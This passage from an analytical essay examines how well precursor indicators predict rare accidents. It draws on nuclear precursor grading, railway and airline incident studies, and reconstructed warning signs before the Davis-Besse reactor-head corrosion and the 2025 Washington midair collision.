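| Both fail, damaging the core | 9 | 1 | 9.0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 35.0 |

The sum is about 35, although only nine accidents happened. Without the accidents, it is still 26. The analyst allows for the chance that a working generator might have failed, but not that a failed one might have worked, so the errors all go in the same direction.

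Counting the successes as well avoids the problem. In this example the generators failed 600 times in 20,000 attempts to start, which gives the correct failure probability of 0.03 and therefore the correct expectation of nine accidents. Johnson and Rasmuson propose a statistical method that uses both successes and failures.

Vicki Bier developed another method, as did Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applies these methods and the simple sum to precursors from 1990 to 1993 and compares the results. It could compare the estimates only with one another, because nobody knows the true frequency of core damage. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) tests several methods on simulated data, where the researcher sets the true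 frequency.

Missing events can make the estimate too low. In 1990 analysts graded 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. By 1997 they were setting none aside. The models and selection rules also changed repeatedly, so Sattison warns against inferring long-term trends in risk from the programme's reports. The estimated accident frequency fell to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 1980 and 1981, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure. Sattison attributes this to more reliable systems and added protection, but the estimate is too rough to show precisely how much safer the plants had become.

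Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996) reviewed the programme's methods in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*. They judged the programme useful but called for more care in interpreting its results. That seems right, since the biases matter less when comparing how close two events came to an accident than when estimating the accident rate.

### Whether the grades are circular

A backtest is meant to check an assumption about safety, but the risk model used to grade the events may contain the same assumption. Suppose a plant's managers assume that its two generators will almost never fail together, and they track an indicator meant to show whether this is still true. If the risk model includes the same assumption and the assumption is wrong, it will grade losses of grid power too low. The investigator may then discard the events that would have tested the indicator.

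If the true probability of a shared failure in the storm example is 0.01 rather than 0.001, the grade rises from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³, and the storm becomes a significant precursor. An error of this size is possible because the probability of shared failures is hard to estimate. According to a technical report in the NRC's library, one estimation technique sometimes gives probabilities several orders of magnitude too high, while others can give ones that are too low.

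Models can also leave out relevant systems. The Reactor Safety Study had not considered the type of system whose false signal started the 1977 event at Davis-Besse. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the assumptions needed to calculate a core damage frequency are typically unrealistic and make the result too low. A common difficulty is that equipment may be more likely to fail in an accident than in a routine test. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) treats this as something a statistical model must represent, and notes that precursors provide much information about how failures in different systems are related.

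Defenders of the programme can partly answer this criticism, because a grade combines the model with facts about what actually failed, and the facts count for more as an event comes closer to an accident. The table below shows how the storm's grade changes if the model's figure for a generator failing on its own is half the true value.

| What happened in the storm | Grade using 0.03 | Grade using 0.06 |
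|---|---|---|
| Both generators started | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One generator failed | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 6.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Both generators failed | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The error more than doubles the first grade but doesn't affect the last, and the three events stay in the same order. However, the last grade depends entirely on the estimate that the crew would fail to restore power one time in ten, and it is hard to predict what people will do in an emergency. In the data sheet for the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, the accident sequence required the operators to fail to close the second valve, which is close to the mistake that Corcoran says few engineers expected before Three Mile Island.

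Precursors can also expose faults in a risk model. Sattison argues that a model may be inadequate if analysts observe a noteworthy event that they cannot place in it. In the programme's first study, analysts had standard models for only four kinds of upset and had to build new ones for events that did not fit. The NRC's objectives for the programme still include improving its models, for example in how they represent shared failures.

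This works only if someone notices that an event does not fit the model. Most of the screening criteria describe known kinds of problem, so a new kind may pass the screening only if a reviewer judges that it could have led to core damage. A wrong probability is harder to spot than a missing sequence, because the event still fits the model but gets the wrong grade.

An investigator can reduce the circularity by changing the doubtful assumption and grading the events again. If the indicator performs about as well on the new list, its result does not depend on that assumption. Ranking the events by how many safeguards were still working also helps, because it requires no probabilities. That ranking puts the three storms in the same order as the risk model does, though it cannot show whether losing a generator is worse than losing a pump.

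## Whether frequent aviation incidents track rare accidents

NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation has received more reports in a single month than the number of precursors the NRC counted in a decade. With so many events, an investigator could test indicators in much finer detail, or use the number of incidents as an indicator. Both approaches assume that incidents are related to accidents, but the evidence for this in aviation is weak. The National Academy of Engineering committee accepted the assumption, listing among the benefits of precursor programmes that a trend in reports can reveal whether accidents are becoming more likely.

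### What the US programmes record

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a collection of voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on unsafe occurrences and hazardous situations. These reports can explain things no instrument records, such as why a crew misread an instruction. They help investigators find precursors and learn what people knew at the time. Because the reports omit airline names, they rarely help to reconstruct one airline's past indicator readings.

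In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own airline. The airline, the FAA and usually a labour union review the reports together. The airline knows which fleet and month each report came from, so it can compare the reports with its training and maintenance records.

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses data recorded on ordinary flights, so it does not depend on anyone deciding to report. Airlines download the data, and software flags departures from set limits, such as a steep descent close to the ground. NASA's *Discovering Precursors to Aviation Safety Incidents* notes that modern aircraft record hundreds of parameters every second. If the airline kept the data, FOQA is the best of the sources for reconstructing past indicator readings. An investigator can apply a new threshold to old flights and use the many uneventful flights as control periods.

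The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS) pools data from these and other programmes, which can reveal patterns too rare for any one airline to notice. Airlines contribute on condition that the FAA does not use the data to punish them, and outside researchers generally cannot get the raw records.

Pooling data works only if the programmes describe events in the same way. In testimony reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, Gerald Dillingham of the US Government Accountability Office described two FAA programmes that examined cases of aircraft flying too close together. The programmes did not share a common set of contributing factors, so analysts had difficulty comparing their data.

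An investigator can get data on outcomes from the public database of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which the FAA says covers events since 1982. The NTSB counts an event as an accident if it causes death, serious injury or substantial damage. The FAA keeps a separate database of less serious events, such as a bird strike that did little damage to the aircraft.

### The common-cause hypothesis

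People who expect incidents to track accidents usually rely on the common-cause hypothesis, which holds that minor incidents and serious accidents have the same causes. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) traces this hypothesis to H. W. Heinrich, who worked in the insurance industry and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar mishaps, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. He also sorted 50,000 accidents by cause and reported that the main causes were the same at all three levels of severity.

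Heinrich's evidence was thin. He gave each accident a single cause, seems to have done all the sorting himself and published no check on whether he sorted them consistently. Later editions of the book left the analysis out. Two co-authors prepared the 1980 edition, which rejected the hypothesis and pointed out that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of less serious injuries.

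Wright argues that both Heinrich and his critics confused the hypothesis that incidents and accidents have similar causes with the separate claim that the ratio between them stays constant. For example, a near miss and a fatal crash at a level crossing can both happen because a driver tried to beat the train, but the number of deaths also depends on the train's speed and how many people are in the car. If the railway slows its trains, deaths may fall even though drivers take as many chances as before.

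If incidents and accidents share causes, studying incidents is a sensible way to find things to fix. To serve as an indicator, the incident count must also rise before accidents become more likely. Shared causes alone do not guarantee this, so the distinction is important for a backtest.

### Tests of shared causes

Wright tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents at one UK railway company. Seventeen had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. She coded each incident using a list of 21 kinds of cause, such as inattention, fatigue and poor maintenance, and assigned 750 causes. She compared each kind's share of the causes across the three levels of severity. Only three kinds differed significantly: training, procedures and knowledge-based errors, which are mistakes people make when they have to work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Wright concluded that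 there was "qualified support" for the hypothesis.

The support is weaker than three differences out of 21 might suggest. Wright counted the absence of a significant difference in the hypothesis's favour, so a small sample makes the hypothesis easier to pass, and all the causes in the most serious group came from 17 incidents. Wright also found no significant differences when she sorted the causes into four broad categories. But equipment accounted for about 14% of the causes of near misses and 5% of the causes of deaths and injuries. For the category that includes training, maintenance and communication with managers, the shares were about 6% and 13%. Both differences would have been significant at the usual 5% level, but Wright used a stricter level because she was making several comparisons. This is normal practice for avoiding spurious differences, but here it favoured the hypothesis.

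Some of the differences may also be artifacts of how events were investigated and reported. The company investigated deaths and injuries through formal inquiries, which went deeper than its other investigations, while information about some near misses came from drivers' confidential reports. Investigators who look more closely are more likely to find a problem with training.

*Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compares accidents and near misses at one UK railway company. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) tests the hypothesis on Dutch trains that had passed a red signal, and reports that accidents and near misses had the same pattern of causes. Every event in that study began with the same kind of failure, so one would expect the causes to be more similar than in a mixture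 of all railway incidents.

Studies outside the railways have had mixed results. Wright reports that Salminen and colleagues compared 20 fatal with 79 serious but non-fatal workplace accidents in Finland and found that the contributing factors were distributed differently. In 371 reports from blood transfusion services, Kaplan and colleagues found that near misses and actual events had similar causes when the actual or potential harm was serious, but not when the event was harmless. That suggests investigators should compare accidents only with near misses that could have caused serious harm.

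Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, restate the hypothesis as the claim that similar networks of factors contribute to near misses and to adverse outcomes. This is closer to how investigators now think about accidents than Heinrich's idea of one cause per event. But two kinds of event could have similar networks of causes and still become more or less frequent at different times.

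When researchers compare counts directly, they often find a weak relationship. In 1993, Tinline and a colleague found little or no correlation between injuries that kept chemical workers off the job and leaks of hazardous material, either within companies or across them. Andrew Hale found a likely reason at a Dutch chemical plant, where nearly all such injuries happened during activities like walking around the site or using the stairs. Wright fairly objects that the 1993 study did not examine causes, but it did measure the correlation, which a manager needs to know before using injury counts as a warning of leaks.

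### Airline incidents and the risk of death

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has made the most direct comparisons for US airlines. He measures safety by the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it:

Q = V / N

N is the number of flights, and V is the sum of the proportions of passengers killed on each flight. If an airline makes 10 million flights and has two fatal accidents, one that kills everyone on board and one that kills 20%, V is 1.2 and Q is about 1 in 8 million. The measure ignores flight length because a nonstop flight's risk is uncorrelated with the length of its route, according to *Airline Safety*, a 1989 paper by Barnett and Higgins.

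Barnett and Alexander Wang compared this risk with the rate of nonfatal events at each major US airline from January 1990 to March 1996, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). If airlines with more incidents were more dangerous, the correlations would be positive. All of them were negative:

| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
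|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Barnett and Wang concluded that nonfatal events do not help measure current safety performance. The table gives no reason to rank airlines by their incidents, but it is weak evidence that incidents are uninformative. The comparison included only airlines with annual revenue above $1 billion. If there were ten of them, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant.

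The large, long-established airlines may have been equally safe, with death rates that differed only by chance. If so, no indicator could have predicted the differences. Barnett and Wang found that from 1987 to 1996, USAir's passengers had about five times the risk of those on the other airlines in this group, but in the previous decade they had about a fifth of the others' risk. The later figures came from only 15 fatal accidents across all these airlines, and Barnett and Wang calculated that chance alone would give one airline as large a share as USAir's about 11% of the time. They therefore found no significant evidence that the airlines differed in safety.

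Trends over time count more against the idea that incidents track accidents. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major US airlines doubled, yet passengers' risk of death fell by two thirds. *Measure for measure* (Barnett, 2007) adds that accidents on US domestic jets more than doubled over that period, while disastrous ones, which killed more than half the passengers, fell by a factor of eight. Anyone using the total as an indicator would have raised an alarm while safety was greatly improving.

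Part of the explanation may be that more people survived accidents. Fire-retardant materials and floor lighting help passengers escape from a burning aircraft but don't prevent crashes. Like the slower trains at the level crossing, such changes weaken the connection between accidents and deaths even if the causes of accidents stay the same.

Barnett also compared yearly figures for US airlines from 1987 to 2006. The risk of death had a correlation of −0.18 with accidents per departure and 0.41 with the rate of fatal accidents. With 20 years of data, a correlation must be about 0.44 or higher to be statistically significant, and neither is. The rate of aircraft destroyed had a higher correlation with the risk of death, 0.56, but partly because a crash that kills everyone on board usually destroys the aircraft too.

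These later years come closest to a fresh test of the earlier finding, and the accident total again did not track the risk of death. However, neither analysis involved choosing an indicator and a threshold using one set of years and then testing them on another. The categories were also very broad. Both a crash landing and turbulence that breaks a passenger's leg count as accidents, so the results do not show whether some particular kind of incident is a useful warning.

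Barnett thinks some nonfatal accidents are reassuring. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip without any deaths. He is right that the landing reflected well on the pilots, but the flight also relied on the false assumption that the aircraft had enough fuel. An indicator of fuelling errors should get credit for an alarm before that flight, even though everyone survived.

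### Matching incidents to types of accident

A total count of incidents mostly reflects the most frequent types, which are rarely the ones that kill people. The invented figures below are for a group of airlines that operates the same number of flights in both years.

| Type of incident | Year 1 | Year 5 | Chance that each one becomes a fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird strikes | 900 | 700 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
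| Approaches that are too low | 80 | 60 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Aircraft passing too close together | 20 | 40 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | |

The total falls by 20%, but the risk of a collision doubles. Multiplying each count by its chance of a fatal accident and adding the results gives about 0.015 expected fatal accidents in the first year and 0.024 in the fifth, an increase of nearly 60%. This weighting resembles the NRC's use of conditional probabilities and has the same weakness, because someone has to estimate the chances in the last column. The investigator can avoid that estimate by tracking close passes separately and testing them against collisions.

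Hale proposed much the same thing for industrial accidents. According to Wright, Hale would replace Heinrich's single pyramid of incidents with a separate one for each type of accident, and include only near misses that could have led to that type. On this view, a count of small leaks might help in estimating the risk of a serious leak, but a count of staff who trip on the stairs would not.

Flight-data guidance published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, already follows this approach for controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground or water. It recommends monitoring precursors such as a wrong altimeter setting, flight below the minimum altitude for the area and descent below the proper approach path. An airline can look for all of these in recorded flight data, though it may also need a terrain database. Each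 has an obvious connection to the accident. For example, a crew with a wrong altimeter setting may be lower than it thinks.

For midair collisions, such as the one near Washington in January 2025, the corresponding frequent incident is a loss of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Rosenkrans (2014) reports about 150 losses of separation per million flights in the parts of European airspace that have such rules. Speakers at a safety forum in Brussels that year treated reports of these events as critical indicators because a collision would be so severe. That severity is a good reason to monitor losses of separation, but it does not show that collisions become more likely when losses of separation increase.

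Where incidents happen may matter as much as their type. Barnett and Wang estimated that the risk of death on flights between rich and developing countries from 1987 to 1996 was about 1 in 600,000, whether the airline came from a rich or a developing country. The risk on international flights among rich countries was 1 in 5 million. They suggest that the flying environment may explain differences in safety better than the airline does. If so, an investigator who sorts incidents by airline could miss a hazard that would be obvious from counts by airport or route.

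Matching incidents to accidents by type or place leaves fewer incidents in each group, so chance has more influence on the count. Someone also has to decide which incidents could have ended in the accident in question. In Wright's railway programme, the staff who reported an incident judged its potential consequences, and they rated a third of all incidents as potentially fatal. The programme's administrators then tried their own rating scheme, which proved unreliable. Even when drivers make the same mistake and pass a red signal, the track layout often determines whether the train could hit another.

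Data mining is another way to choose incidents. Researchers have compared NTSB accident reports on US commercial flights with four databases of incidents, looking for factors significantly associated with the accidents. This can suggest which types of incident deserve attention. But a factor may be more common in accident reports because it makes an incident harder to survive, or because accident investigators look for it more carefully. Researchers would still need to show, using data from later years, that accidents become more likely after incidents with that factor become more frequent.

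The choice of accident type also depends on what an organisation most wants to prevent. *Changes in Frequency of the Severity and Type of Aviation Accidents* (Evans, 2020), a NASA analysis of US accidents from 1987 to 2016, assesses risk using separate counts of accidents, fatal accidents, injuries and deaths. A type of accident that causes many injuries may cause few deaths, so an indicator that tracks an airline's injuries may be no use for preventing a crash.

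All the voluntary counts also depend on how willing people are to report, which can change when safety does not.

In *Gap Analysis for the Development of an IASMS for Commercial Aviation Operations*, NASA researchers Stephens and Oza (2025) examine what airlines still lack for an "in-time" safety management system, which would monitor their operations for precursors and respond before they lead to an accident. Such a system would need indicators that still work when conditions change. *Risk Precursor Analysis of Commercial Aviation Safety Variables in the Post-COVID-19 Era*, a George Washington University thesis, describes a significant gap in pilot experience and degraded maintenance cycles at US airlines as demand surged after the pandemic. A type of incident that was harmless with experienced crews may be more dangerous with new ones, so an indicator that passed a backtest on flights before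 2020 would need to be tested again on flights since then.

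## Past readings reconstructed for Davis-Besse and the 2025 Washington collision

If nobody tracked an indicator at the time, an investigator has to rebuild its readings from sources such as maintenance logs, inspection videos and radar tracks. The corrosion that workers found at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2002 and the midair collision near Washington in 2025 are two well-documented cases that show what this involves.

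The investigator first defines the indicator precisely enough for a clerk to compute it, then picks a series of past dates, such as the end of each month, and calculates the reading for each from the records that existed by then. Every record therefore needs two dates, one for when the event happened and one for when anybody could have known about it. A month whose log is missing gets no reading, because a zero would count the missing log as evidence of safety.

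It also helps to note how people explained the readings at the time, because a reading that looks alarming now may have had a reasonable innocent explanation then.

### What workers found at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2008) records that the owner then found signs of cracks running through the walls of three nozzles. The nozzles are tubes that carry the control-rod drives through the reactor vessel's steel lid, called the head. The reactor's water contains boric acid, which can corrode the head if it leaks out.

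In March, workers repairing one of the nozzles found a cavity beside it, about 6.6 inches long and up to 5 inches wide. The acid had eaten through the six-inch steel and left only a stainless steel lining about 0.3 inches thick. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, notes that the lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. Engineers had not designed the lining to hold the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

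The lining held, so Davis-Besse was a precursor, not an accident. The grade usually quoted from the NRC's precursor programme is 6 × 10⁻³, or roughly a 1 in 170 chance of core damage, which makes the event a significant precursor. Analysts calculated the grade after they knew about the cavity, so it cannot serve as a past reading. Because there was no accident, the lead times below run back from the cavity's discovery in March 2002.

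### The regulator's colour-coded indicators

Since April 2000 the NRC has used a colour scheme to rate plants. Every quarter, owners send it figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and each figure falls into a green, white, yellow or red band. Green means performance is in the expected range, and red is the most serious. The NRC also gives inspectors' findings a colour, and a plant with anything worse than green can expect more inspections.

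The scheme gave no warning of the corrosion. According to GAO, the NRC consistently assessed Davis-Besse's operator as a "good performer" in the years when the head was probably corroding, and therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016), a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that the NRC announced in April 2002 that Davis-Besse was among the country's top-performing plants, and reported on the same day that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island.

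Davis-Besse's indicators were presumably all green, because its overall rating placed it under the NRC's lightest oversight, which requires every indicator and inspection finding to be green. Anyone scoring the scheme should take each indicator's colour from the quarterly returns rather than rely on this inference.

The indicators could have stayed green because the one for coolant leaks compared only leakage from identified sources with the limit in the plant's licence. It did not count a leak that nobody had traced, and no other indicator measured the condition of the head. The scheme was less than two years old when workers found the cavity, so it has no official readings for the years when the leak began.

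### Leakage that nobody could trace

Davis-Besse measured unidentified leakage, which is coolant lost without a known cause. In *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*, Bergendahl (2002) sent the NRC the owner's investigation of the corrosion, which includes a study of possible "lead indicators". The investigators thought a crack had probably broken through the wall of the worst nozzle between 1994 and 1996. At first, the leak would have been far too small for any installed system to detect.

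Leakage would have been a poor indicator for years afterwards too. It peaked at about 0.3 gallons per minute in the operating cycle before the 1991 refuelling and 0.4 in the next one, when many of the flanges joining the control-rod drives to the nozzles were leaking. In the cycle that ended in 1998, by which time the nozzle had probably cracked through, it averaged 0.05. An alarm set at 0.2 would have sounded in both earlier cycles but probably not in the later one.

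Those earlier alarms would have indicated real leaks. But the flanges had leaked for years, and people at the plant had come to expect boric acid on the head. Even in the worst years of flange leakage, the plant did not exceed its licence limit of one gallon per minute for unidentified leakage.

### Air coolers that kept clogging

The air coolers gave a clearer signal. Three large fan units cool the air inside the containment building by drawing it over coils carrying cold lake water. If coolant leaks anywhere in the building, fine particles of boric acid can drift into the coolers and stick to the damp metal. Staff could detect the buildup from a drop in air pressure inside the coolers, and they recorded when they had to clean them.

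| Period | Cleanings | Apparent source of the acid | Months before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1998 to May 1999 | 17 | Leaking safety valves | 40 to 34 |
| June and July 1999 | 2 | Unclear, since staff had fixed the valve problem in May | 33 to 32 |
| June to Dec 2000 | 5 | Possibly leaking flanges | 21 to 15 |
| Jan to May 2001 | 4 | Possibly leaking flanges | 14 to 10 |
| June 2001 to Feb 2002 | 0 | | 9 to 1 |

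The first 17 cleanings of the coolers had a good explanation. In the autumn of 1998 engineers realised that the pipes carrying steam away from the safety valves might bend under an uneven load. As a temporary remedy, staff broke the discs that sealed the pipes, so any steam that seeped past the valves went into the building. The coolers began to foul soon afterwards. Counting every cleaning as a sign of corrosion would give a lead time of more than three years, but the early cleanings probably had another cause, at least in part.

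The two cleanings in the summer of 1999 are harder to dismiss, because a modification in May had dealt with the valves. A note from July also mentions a "rust color" in the boric acid, so iron must have been getting into it from somewhere.

When the fouling came back in June 2000, people could blame leaking flanges because they did not yet know whether repairs made that spring had worked. The 2002 inspection showed that the repairs had worked. There was some earlier evidence against this explanation, since flanges had leaked between 1993 and 1998 without fouling the coolers.

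One could use this history to write a rule that raises an alarm if the coolers need cleaning after staff have fixed the leak they blamed for the fouling. It would not have raised an alarm in 1992, when a leaking steam generator flange fouled the coolers and the fouling stopped after the repair. It would have raised one in June 1999, 33 months before the discovery, and another in June 2000. Because the rule comes from this same history, a real test would need cooler records from other plants, including many with sound reactor heads.

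The coolers also needed no cleaning after May 2001, when the danger was greatest and the cavity was probably still growing. The owner's investigators suggested that the leak may have begun to produce larger particles, which settled before they reached the coolers, but they admitted that this was conjecture. An indicator that counted cleanings over the previous six months would have read zero at the end of December 2001. Bergendahl's report concludes that fouling alone could not be directly correlated with a leaking nozzle.

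### Plugged filters and rust on the head

Two radiation monitors continuously drew air from the building through filters. The filters collected unusual amounts of boric acid and iron, and staff had to replace them frequently. Here too, some of the trouble had a familiar explanation. Moisture had been getting into the sampling pipes since at least 1992.

The monitors' readings are harder to interpret than the state of their filters. Staff recorded the level of radioactive iodine every month from late 1992, and it clearly rose. But the plant had defective fuel, which put more iodine into the coolant, so the same leak would have given a higher reading. The investigators tried to correct for this by dividing the monitor's output by the radioactivity of the coolant. The ratio still rose, but the data were too scattered for them to distinguish a leaking nozzle from any other leak.

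In the autumn of 2001 the iodine detectors often went off the top of their scale, which disabled alarms on the monitors' other channels. Staff removed the carbon filters in November, and that took the iodine channels out of service. A reconstruction should therefore show no iodine readings for the last months before the discovery.

The most direct evidence was on the head itself. During the 1998 refuelling, inspectors saw reddish boric acid flowing out of small openings around its base. In 2000 the deposits were red and hard enough to obstruct a camera. Workers were scheduled to spend 30 person-hours cleaning the head that April, but they spent 282 and left some of the acid behind. Nobody evaluated in writing whether it was safe to leave it there. The engineer in charge was running out of time, and the plant intended to cut larger access openings at the next refuelling.

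Red deposits suggest corroding steel, and an alarm based on their colour would have had a lead time of about four years. But it would also have sounded in 1993, when inspectors photographed reddish-brown deposits on a nozzle, although the investigators think the crack had not yet broken through.

### A ranking that worked

The best warning at Davis-Besse came from knowledge of how nozzles crack. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found leaks from nozzles that had cracked in an unexpected place. The NRC responded in August with a bulletin that set out how to rank reactors by their susceptibility to such cracks and asked owners of the most susceptible ones to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse ranked seventh. Lochbaum reports that eight of the top twelve reactors had leaks and a ninth had cracks that had not yet leaked.

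This is close to a proper test, because the NRC ranked the reactors before it knew the inspection results. Scoring the ranking fully would also require the results for reactors lower on the list. The ranking gave about seven months' warning of cracks at Davis-Besse, but nobody had foreseen that a crack could lead to a cavity of that size.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted helicopter path that follows the river's east bank. The jet was about to land on runway 33, whose approach path crosses the route at low altitude.

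A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water. On the night of the accident, the helicopter was above the 200-foot limit, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), includes counts of earlier encounters between commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport. Analysts took the counts from radar data for October 2021 to December 2024, when there were 944,179 commercial operations (takeoffs and landings). The rates below are those counts divided by that total.

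| Separation of less than | Events | Per month | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390 | 1.6% (1 in 62) |
| 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 5.4 | 0.022% (1 in 4,500) |
| 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 | 0.009% (1 in 11,100) |

The 15,214 events include those in the lower two rows. The NTSB's table lists the 85 events closest in height as 0.004% of operations, but the counts in that table give 0.009%.

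Many of the 15,214 events involved no immediate danger, since aircraft could be almost a nautical mile (about 6,000 feet) apart and still be counted. The many news reports that described all of them as close calls were misleading. Most of the encounters probably broke no rule. Controllers near the airport normally had to keep airplanes and helicopters 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, unless a pilot reported seeing the other aircraft and agreed to stay clear of it. This arrangement, called visual separation, has no minimum distance, and the radar data do not show when it was in use.

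The larger count is still informative because every event in it was inside the normal minimum. It gives a rough idea of how often safety depended on the assumption that a pilot who reported seeing an aircraft had seen the right one and would avoid it. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's instructor twice told the controller that the crew had the jet in sight, but investigators believe the crew did not know a collision was imminent.

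### Whether the rate was rising

These figures are averages over 39 months, so they can't show whether encounters were becoming more common. If the close events happened at random at 2.2 a month, an alarm triggered by a single event would have sounded in about nine months out of ten. It would have sounded before the accident, but also during three years without a collision.

Other evidence suggests the hazard had existed for a long time. A military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013. Another set of radar data, which the FAA used mainly to study efficiency, contains 348 encounters within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4 between January 2018 and February 2025. The NTSB gives an average of 5.6 a month, which implies about 62 months of data. The period covers 86 months, so about two years seem to be missing from the calculation. Identifying a trend would require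 knowing which months are missing.

When airplanes were landing towards the north, controllers sent 8.0% of them to runway 33 in 2019 but only 6.6% in 2024, so heavier use of that runway can't explain a rise between those years.

An indicator that is always high cannot be used to predict when an accident will happen, but it might still show where one is likely. The natural way to test this is to compare its readings with those from another airport over the same period.

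### What other airports would have shown

The only comparison in the NTSB report is falsely reassuring. From February 2020 to February 2025, TCAS, the airliners' collision-avoidance device, issued 13.9 resolution advisories (instructions to climb or descend) per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257. A safety analyst using this rate to choose which airports to investigate would have had little reason to pick Reagan National.

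The rate was low partly because TCAS does not issue resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet. Its designers set this limit to avoid nuisance alerts near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together. HSE would call this measuring in the wrong place, because the helicopter on Route 4 and the jet approaching runway 33 were both well below that height. TCAS therefore gave the jet's crew only a less urgent warning of nearby traffic, about 20 seconds before the collision. Roughly half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not store such warnings in a form that airlines could analyse.

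Nobody can say whether 1 in 11,100 is unusually high without a fair comparison, which would apply the same distance limits to radar data from every busy airport with helicopter routes. The FAA analysed airports with charted helicopter routes after the accident, but Homendy told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the analysis did not include Reagan National.

### Who could have computed it

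Before the 2025 Washington collision, the FAA could have tracked close encounters and helicopters flying above their maximum altitude. Its air traffic organisation held the radar data and most of the reports from pilots and controllers, but had not used the radar data for this purpose. Staff of ASIAS, the FAA's data-sharing programme, could also obtain automated measurements of how close aircraft came to each other, but were not actively monitoring them.

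PSA Airlines and the Army had much less data. PSA, which operated the jet, tracked resolution advisories on its own flights but could not see the radar-based measurements. The data it received from ASIAS were three to six months old. The Army accounted for many of the helicopter flights but did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes, and its database of near misses contained no events near the airport.

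NTSB chair Homendy told reporters in March 2025 that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal, but the final report attributes the 15,214 events to radar. The source affects the reconstructed readings because pilots filed only about 18 voluntary reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport. An indicator based on those reports would have shown one or two events a month, compared with 390 from radar.

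Even the radar count depends on choices that people made after the accident. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) says that early and later estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted. There was no standard definition of a close encounter, and in 2024 an analyst would have had no particular reason to count only encounters with helicopters or to choose 1,500 feet as the limit.

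Two other measures are less open to the objection that their criteria were chosen to fit the collision. One is ARIA, an automated system the FAA was already using before the accident. It scored encounters by distance and closing speed and sent the riskiest to human reviewers. ARIA flagged 874 encounters around the airport from June 2022 to May 2025, or about 24 a month. But that total covers every kind of aircraft and includes four months after the accident, when the FAA had restricted helicopter traffic. A backtest would have to leave those months out.

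The other measure follows from Leveson's method. Several Army pilots assumed that they would be clear of airplanes as long as they stayed at or below the maximum altitude, so compliance with that limit was an obvious thing to check. In the 13 months to 30 January 2025, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4, or almost half, went above it at least once. An analyst could see from this that something was wrong without comparing the airport with others. The pilots' assumption was also unsafe because the FAA had never designed the route to keep helicopters apart from airplanes.

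### Readings that moved and people who did not act

The official indicators at Davis-Besse did not cover the part that failed, so a nuclear regulator facing that problem needs to measure something new. Before the Washington collision, people had recorded the relevant events in great detail, but nobody had turned the records into an indicator that could prompt a change to the route. The FAA mainly needed to count the events in the records it already had.

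In both cases, a better indicator could have prevented the event only if someone had acted on it, and the evidence gives little reason to think anyone would have.

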